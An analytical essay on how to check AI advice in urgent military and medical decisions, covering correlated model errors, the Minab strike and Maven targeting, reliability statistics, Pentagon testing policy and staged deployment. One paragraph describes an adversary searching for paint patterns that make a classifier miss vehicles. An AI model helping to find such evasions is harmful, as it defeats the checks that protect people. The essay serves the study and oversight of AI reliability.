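The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that number to no more than about 2.6, the reciprocal of the correlation. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

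Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are differences of opinion. The number of independent votes also varies by task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight models judging other models' responses were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

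Putting Kohli's average correlation into the formula for two checks that each miss 10 percent of errors gives a joint miss rate of 4.5 percent. Across the pairs of models in that study, the correlation ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, which gives joint miss rates of 2.4 to 6.4 percent. These figures are only illustrations, because correlations between wrong answers may differ from correlations between missed errors, but they suggest that the choice of the second model matters.

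Models with different brand names can still behave alike. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their responses together. Responses with similar patterns compress to a smaller file, which gives a measure of how alike the models are. On a scale where zero is chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference to shared failure. Selecting models by the compression measure might therefore halve the shared errors beyond chance, but it wouldn't eliminate them.

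*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI review on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the work, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent. This mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, a stronger outside model, so the gain may have come from the reviewer's ability rather than its independence. A small, cheap outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

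An operator should give the second model the question and the evidence but withhold the first model's conclusion. Song describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers that could see previous conclusions only confirmed them. Finding out why a checker accepts wrong answers also helps. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study using medical images, compares how readily a model accepts its own wrong answers with how readily it accepts those of other models. A checker that accepts both too often needs a stricter threshold, while one that mainly accepts its own should be paired with a different model.

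### Labels, databases and original evidence

A source label can survive reformatting if it is stored separately from the prose. For each claim, the software can store the source's identifier, the date of the original observation, the person or program that drew the conclusion, and the original statement of confidence. Ordinary code then copies these fields into every later document and blocks any report in which one is empty. A language model may reword the claim but has no access to the fields. A boarding order would therefore still show that a chatbot had identified the cargo, even after many offices had reworded the claim. The software would also count three reports with the same source identifier as one piece of evidence.

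The label has to show the date of the source material. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, staff reviewed the building in Minab several times without updating the database, and the imagery they used was seven years old. Labeling that record with the date of its last review could have made it look current. Date labels don't help catch a false claim from a recent source, and they work only if someone reads them or software enforces an age limit.

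Comparison with an independent database can catch an error even when the label looks correct. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. Public maps and military target lists are made by different people from different evidence, so they are less likely to contain the same mistake. A conflict should prompt a review rather than the target's deletion, because public maps also have errors and an enemy could falsify them.

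Checking one database against another can be hard to arrange. In the American military, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database, The Decoder reports. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Connecting the databases would help to find conflicts, but if they had copied the same outdated classification, comparing them would not reveal the error.

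A person who examines the original evidence can catch errors that no one thought to program a check for. The reviewer has to look at the photograph, the manifest or the medicine packet itself, because a summary of it may already contain the mistake. US doctrine includes an optional step of this kind, target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether Central Command used it before the Minab strike.

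The order of the checks also matters. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that people normally review planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if they notice an anomaly. The comparison, which is the tool best suited to finding a new wall, would therefore run only after a person had noticed something wrong. Running it on every target before the human review would give reviewers something specific to look at.

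Human checks also require available, trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting as a dying career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting with AI may outpace human verification (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

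### Target review after Minab

According to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command has since changed its procedures and made wider use of AI to verify intelligence. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

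The argument for using AI here is that there was plenty of evidence at Minab, but nobody put it together. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and software can repeat such a search for 1,000 targets without fatigue. A person familiar with the changes told the Los Angeles Times that the new review had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but we can't tell how well the review works without knowing how many wrong records it missed.

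The new check may share the weakness of the old process. It runs on the same platform, and Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong record may return in the next operation. The check's independence depends mainly on the data it uses. If it only looks for contradictions within the target's file, it will pass a file that is consistently wrong. Comparing the classification with a new satellite image and a public map would give it evidence that the old process lacked.

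Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data even before it could, and they may check less carefully now that it can. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff used to miss 40 percent of wrong records and now miss 80 percent. If the software's misses are independent of theirs, it must catch more than half of the wrong records for fewer to get through than before. It must catch even more if it tends to miss the same records as the staff.

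On balance, the case for the new check is strong if it uses outside evidence and people still examine targets it doesn't flag. Some defence officials privately warn that the chance of another Minab is still high, according to 72news.ru, which also relays Bloomberg.

### Ten seconds, ten minutes and ten hours

A paramedic has ten seconds to decide whether to give a child the dose that an AI system suggests. She can't read sources in that time, and asking the model again or consulting a second one might take too long. The best check is a table of maximum doses by weight that a pharmacist prepared months earlier. Ordinary software can compare the suggested dose with the table in milliseconds. This won't detect a wrong weight, so the screen should show the weight beside the dose and leave the paramedic a few seconds to compare it with the child. If the dose fails either check, she can use a printed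 dose card instead.

A convoy commander has ten minutes to decide whether to cross a bridge that the system reports as open. In the first minute, software can find the latest road reports, compare ten answers, consult a second model and search a civilian list of closures. The first three checks may all depend on one report that is three hours old. If the bridge's status changes once a day on average, that report has a 12 percent chance of being wrong, and agreement between models does not reduce that chance. The commander should spend most of the remaining time trying to reach someone who can see the bridge. If that person would recognise 98 percent of changes, the chance of missing one falls from 12 percent to about 0.2 percent. If nobody answers and the civilian list doesn't show whether the bridge is open, the convoy should wait or take another route.

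A headquarters has ten hours to approve 1,000 planned targets. Software should compare all of them with recent images and public maps, and display the date of the evidence behind each classification. People then need to examine the original evidence, preferably before they see the recorded classification, so that it doesn't shape their judgement. At 30 minutes per target, examining the full list would take 50 people all ten hours. A team of 20 can examine 400 targets, and should start with those the software flagged and those where a mistake would endanger the most civilians. The other 600 should not be approved until someone has examined them, unless the commander can show that waiting would lead to more deaths than an unchecked strike might.

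## How much evidence should come before use

Every check lets some errors through, so anyone who approves an AI system for urgent work needs to know how often the dangerous ones will occur. Testing can measure this for fairly common errors, but for very rare ones it takes longer than most organisations can wait.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes no dangerous error in n test cases. If its true rate of such errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

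(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no errors in 300 cases can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that autonomous systems in high-stakes work need to be right 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time, which would take between 3,000 and 300,000 error-free cases to show.

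A system that barely meets the standard will usually fail the test. With a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, it has a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a true error rate of about 1 in 285,000.

Exposing a bad system is much quicker than proving that a system's errors are very rare. Omni's *Studie*, a Swedish summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a test in which an AI model searched satellite images for military targets and marked an Iranian school in 22 of 32 attempts. Even a system that errs in only one case in ten has a 96 percent chance of making at least one error in 30 independent cases. A tight schedule may therefore excuse an organisation for not proving that errors are very rare, but not for skipping tests altogether.

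Repeated tests of similar cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. If those responses were independent, the rule of three would put the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate at about 2.3 percent. But if the medical condition alone determined whether it erred, the test had only four independent cases, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53 percent.

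### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities expect any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which is 342,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft.

For hardware, manufacturers can calculate the failure rate instead of measuring it directly. If three pumps fail independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why this doesn't work for software. Identical copies of a program contain the same bugs, and programs written by separate teams may also fail on the same inputs. To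 show that such failures coincide rarely enough, engineers would have to test the programs together for about as long as it would take to measure the failure rate directly.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and the tester began with no reason to favour one failure rate over another. Each possible rate λ then gets a weight of e^(−λt), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted t hours. Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over these weights gives

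P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 99 percent chance of completing a 10-hour mission, but only a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. Claims of much higher reliability need strong evidence from another source, such as analysis of a simple design. Large language models can't be analysed this way because their behaviour depends on billions of parameters that nobody can check individually.

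Most AI advisers don't need to meet aviation's standard, since a person can catch some of their errors. But the standard should account for how many questions a system answers. A system that answers 1,000 urgent questions a day and makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 answers will make one about every ten days.

### Why test results expire

The rule of three applies only to the system and mix of cases that were tested. A new version of the model may behave differently. On Toloka's office tasks, for example, GPT-5.6 scored below GPT-5.5. Results from the old version can help in choosing what to test, but they can't be combined with the new version's results.

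The mix of cases can change even if the software doesn't. If 1 percent of 30,000 clean test cases involved fog, the tester has only 300 foggy cases and can claim only that the error rate in fog is below 1 in 100. A unit that moves to a foggy coast would have to rely on that weaker figure. Long testing doesn't remove this problem. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that the Patriot had decades of testing before its batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

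An enemy can make a rare failure common. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible paint patterns makes a classifier overlook a vehicle. An enemy who has a copy of the classifier and tries 10,000 random patterns has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works. If the search succeeds, the enemy can paint that pattern on every vehicle. Random testing would correctly estimate the failure rate for random patterns, but not for patterns an enemy chose because they fool the classifier.

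### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains the US military's main rules on testing autonomous weapons. It requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and retesting when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. It doesn't set a maximum error rate or a number of trials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, senior officials must also approve the weapons the directive covers before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

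The policy may soon change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the latest public version still appears to be from 2023. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

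The directive covers weapon systems but not software that recommends targets to people. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software such as Maven can contribute to as many deaths as a missile's guidance system, so testing the software less thoroughly is hard to justify.

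### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January. The memo directs officials to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

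The memo's main justification for this is that military AI is a race. When soldiers are already under attack, the stronger argument is that delay leads to deaths, but that argument is not in the memo. Hegseth's September memo on defences against drones comes closer to making it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and officials should issue temporary approvals when testing points to a low or manageable risk.

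The complaint about delay has some basis. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy, report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. Models that change every few months may be out of date before they are approved.

Whether testing is worth the delay depends partly on how quickly users would notice a defect. Let q be the chance that a system has a serious defect, and d the chance that a test lasting D days would find it. A sound system saves s lives a day, while a defective one costs h lives a day for T days until someone withdraws it. Testing first saves more lives when

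q · d · h · T > (1 − q) · s · D

The left side is the expected harm that the test prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by waiting. Suppose a sound system saves one life a day, a defective one causes five deaths a day, the chance of a defect is 10 percent, and a 30-day test would catch 80 percent of defects. Waiting for the test means 27 more deaths on average, and the test prevents an average of 0.4 deaths for every day that a defect would have gone unnoticed. Testing first is better if users would take more than about 68 days to notice a defect.

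This favours speed where failures are obvious, as when a defensive system lets a drone through, and testing where they are hard to see, as when software lists a civilian building as a military one. The January memo calls for feedback from operators "within days not years", which would shorten T. But operators can report only the errors they learn about, and a strike on a wrongly chosen target may look like a success on the day.

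The Pentagon also plans to learn from use in battle. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's programme to speed adoption of autonomous weapons, as promising that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems it expands. Exercises can give useful evidence at little risk. Combat gives more realistic evidence, but failures that earlier tests missed can harm soldiers and civilians.

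### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, whose model Claude was then part of Maven, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Explaining the decision on 26 February, its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up the company's offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

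The statement gives no error rates and doesn't define "reliable enough", but published evidence at the time supported caution. Models often gave inconsistent or overconfident answers, and even a much better record would not have shown that lethal errors were as rare as 1 in 10,000. Models have improved since February, so the claim needs to be tested again, and whoever wants to remove the human should have to show that the models are reliable enough.

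Anthropic's choice to draw the line there is harder to explain. Claude was helping rank targets for people to approve, and a model too unreliable to fire by itself could still contribute to wrongful deaths if a hurried officer approved its mistakes. Amodei's position is consistent only if the people who approve the targets can catch those mistakes.

The Pentagon insists that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Kane and Chaudhry agree that leaving such decisions to private companies is problematic. But they argue that when the government can't test what it buys, it weakens its own claim to make those decisions.

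### Who would do the testing

One of the four pillars of Trump's June memorandum is assurance, which includes making sure that AI is reliable and controllable. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum doesn't assign this work to an office or direct any funding to it. They identify two offices that could do it. The Responsible AI Office started building better tests in spring 2026 but lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation lost about half its staff in 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

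The department relies largely on the vendors' own benchmarks instead. Kane and Chaudhry report that Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but all three had missed their deadlines by August 2026. They conclude that the Pentagon cannot independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the staff cuts and missed deadlines are factual claims that the department could dispute if they were wrong.

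Their proposal would speed up security accreditation, which checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, by making it provisional and adding continuous monitoring. It would protect a separate evaluation of whether the model does its job. That evaluation would test the model on classified operational data and compare its performance with that of human analysts. Universities and federally funded research centres would repeat it for each new version. The proposal addresses much of the Pentagon's complaint about paperwork without waiving the tests that could reveal a dangerous model.

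### Pfaff and the fit of the team

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, questions whether a model's reliability is the right thing to measure. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, accepts reliability as the measure for software that identifies vehicles or describes present conditions, because someone can in principle check the answer. The measure suits plans and predictions of enemy behaviour less well, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern in the data.

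For such uses, Pfaff would judge how well the whole team of people and machines fits its environment. Representational fit is whether the team detects the relevant information and presents it clearly. Inferential fit is whether its explanations are plausible and suit the situation. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions and whether the team revises its view in response to feedback. Commanders would assess all three repeatedly, watching for signs that the team's understanding no longer matches events.

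Pfaff is right that testing a model without the officers who use it can mislead. A model that errs in 5 percent of cases is safer than one that errs in 2 percent if officers catch 80 percent of the first model's errors and none of the second's, because errors then get through in only 1 percent of the first model's cases. Kane and Chaudhry also call for experiments on how closely operators examine a system's output at wartime speed.

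But it is hard to set a pass mark for fit, and an organisation could use the idea to excuse poor accuracy. Pfaff compares the trust that matters in war to a predator's trust in its senses, which need only let it catch enough prey to survive. The comparison works for missed opportunities but not for attacks on the wrong people, who get no benefit from the attacker's successes elsewhere. Plans also contain many facts that someone can check, such as what a building is. A sensible evaluation would test those facts for accuracy and use exercises to judge the team's planning.

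### Better than which human?

Supporters of early use often argue that a system need only do better than the human it replaces, because keeping the human would then lead to avoidable deaths. This standard can also make testing much easier. For example, 3,000 cases without a dangerous error are enough to show that a system does better than people who make one in every 1,000 cases.

The argument works if the system takes over the same decisions under the same conditions and makes errors that are no worse. Whether they are worse depends largely on which human it is compared with. Software that beats an exhausted junior doctor at 4 a.m. may do worse than a rested specialist. An organisation can also lower the human standard by cutting staff, as the Pentagon did with its civilian harm teams. A fair comparison would then include the people the organisation could have employed, not only those it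 kept.

Test conditions matter just as much. Maven's 2024 accuracy score was much lower than that of human analysts in the same evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, so by this standard Maven was not ready to replace them. Nobody outside the programme can say which is more accurate today. A fair repeat would give Maven and the analysts the same images and deadlines, and report results for foggy and clear days separately.

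Some errors don't appear in test scores. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the night in 2019 when US forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. In a detection test, Maven would have scored higher than the human observers, but if Barakat's account is true, its detection of the vehicle led to the deaths of two civilians.

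Software may also fail in ways that individual people don't. Waymo's cars in San Francisco stopped to wait for the same remote office, whereas human drivers make many separate mistakes. A comparison of average accident rates would not show this difference.

A system that makes fewer errors per decision can still cause more harm if it leads to more decisions. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but triples the number of strikes, wrong strikes rise by 50 percent. Kane and Chaudhry report that Project Maven puts its recent pace at 5,000 targets in a day, compared with about 1,000 on the first day of the war with Iran. A full comparison would also count any deaths that the extra strikes prevented, which are much harder to measure.

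### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi looked for signs of such effects in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. The analysis compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes and reported civilian casualties from the two years before Maven's arrival with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts in the first two rows, and the third is calculated from them.

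| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from roughly 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5, but with so few strikes, that difference could be due to chance.

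Neither increase shows what effect Maven had. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have raised the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. Most importantly, the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so nobody can compare strikes with and without it.

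The counts are uncertain too. They are minimums based largely on local reports, and US Africa Command has disputed some of them. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information for the years before 2019. If recording methods changed partway through the second period, part of the difference may come from that change.

The data therefore don't show that Maven killed more civilians, but they don't support the claim that it made targeting safer either. There were also reasons to doubt the technology. Bot Mutiny cites figures from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that put the first models' accuracy at detecting objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions below 30 percent, and sometimes below 10 percent. These figures are not specific to Somalia. A stronger study would need a log of AI use for every strike, and would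 compare strikes made under the same rules in similar places.

### Introducing a system in stages

An organisation can widen its use of a model as evidence accumulates, rather than waiting for near-certainty or releasing the model to everyone after 30 days. CSET recommends that military commanders specify when, where and in what context forces may use a decision-support system, recertify units regularly and document every incident. An organisation could combine these measures with a background trial and carry them out in sequence.

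| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow use | The system processes live cases, but the people deciding don't see its output | Error rate and speed on real cases | How people respond to its advice |
| Limited use | A few trained teams use it in set places, first for reversible decisions | How well people and the system perform together | Rare disasters, and performance elsewhere |
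| Wider use | More teams use it and report errors and near misses | Rarer errors, and changes over time | Errors that nobody notices |

Shadow use partly answers the objection that testing takes too long, because it can begin as soon as a model is available. At 1,000 targets a day, the system would process 3,000 cases in three days. Checking them would take longer, about four working days for 50 reviewers spending 30 minutes on each. The reviewers must also check cases where the system and the staff agreed, since both may have relied on the same outdated record. If they found no dangerous errors and the cases were independent, the rate of such errors would probably be below 1 in 1,000.

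That would justify limited use, not general release. Here the best evidence comes from giving the system to randomly chosen teams and comparing their results with other teams' results, as the trials in Copenhagen and Nairobi did. The organisation learns whether people follow wrong advice or ignore good advice, which shadow use can't reveal.

During wider use, the organisation has to count uses as well as incidents. If staff report only a share r of dangerous errors, and nobody reports one in n uses, the upper limit becomes

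p ≈ 3 / (r · n)

After 30,000 uses with no reported errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 10,000 if staff report every error, but it rises to 1 in 1,000 if they report only a tenth of them. Regular checks on a random sample of cases can help estimate the share of errors that staff report. Every report should include the model's version and whether a person relied on its output. The US military has been slow to share even basic information of this kind. According to Airwars, it first publicly linked individual strikes to Maven in February 2024, more than six years after introducing the system.

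The organisation should write its withdrawal criteria before the first stage, when nobody depends on the system. Suppose it will tolerate one serious error in 10,000 uses and expects 20,000 uses a month. It could suspend the system at the sixth error in a month. A system that just meets the standard would reach six errors in only 1.7 percent of months, while one with five times that error rate would do so in 93 percent. For an error that could kill many people at once, a single case should be enough to suspend use until investigators find the cause.

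A new model version should go back to shadow use, though perhaps for a shorter time if it behaves much like the old one. The system should also be tested again when it moves to a new region or the enemy adopts a new tactic. Withdrawing the system is realistic only if staff can still do the work themselves.
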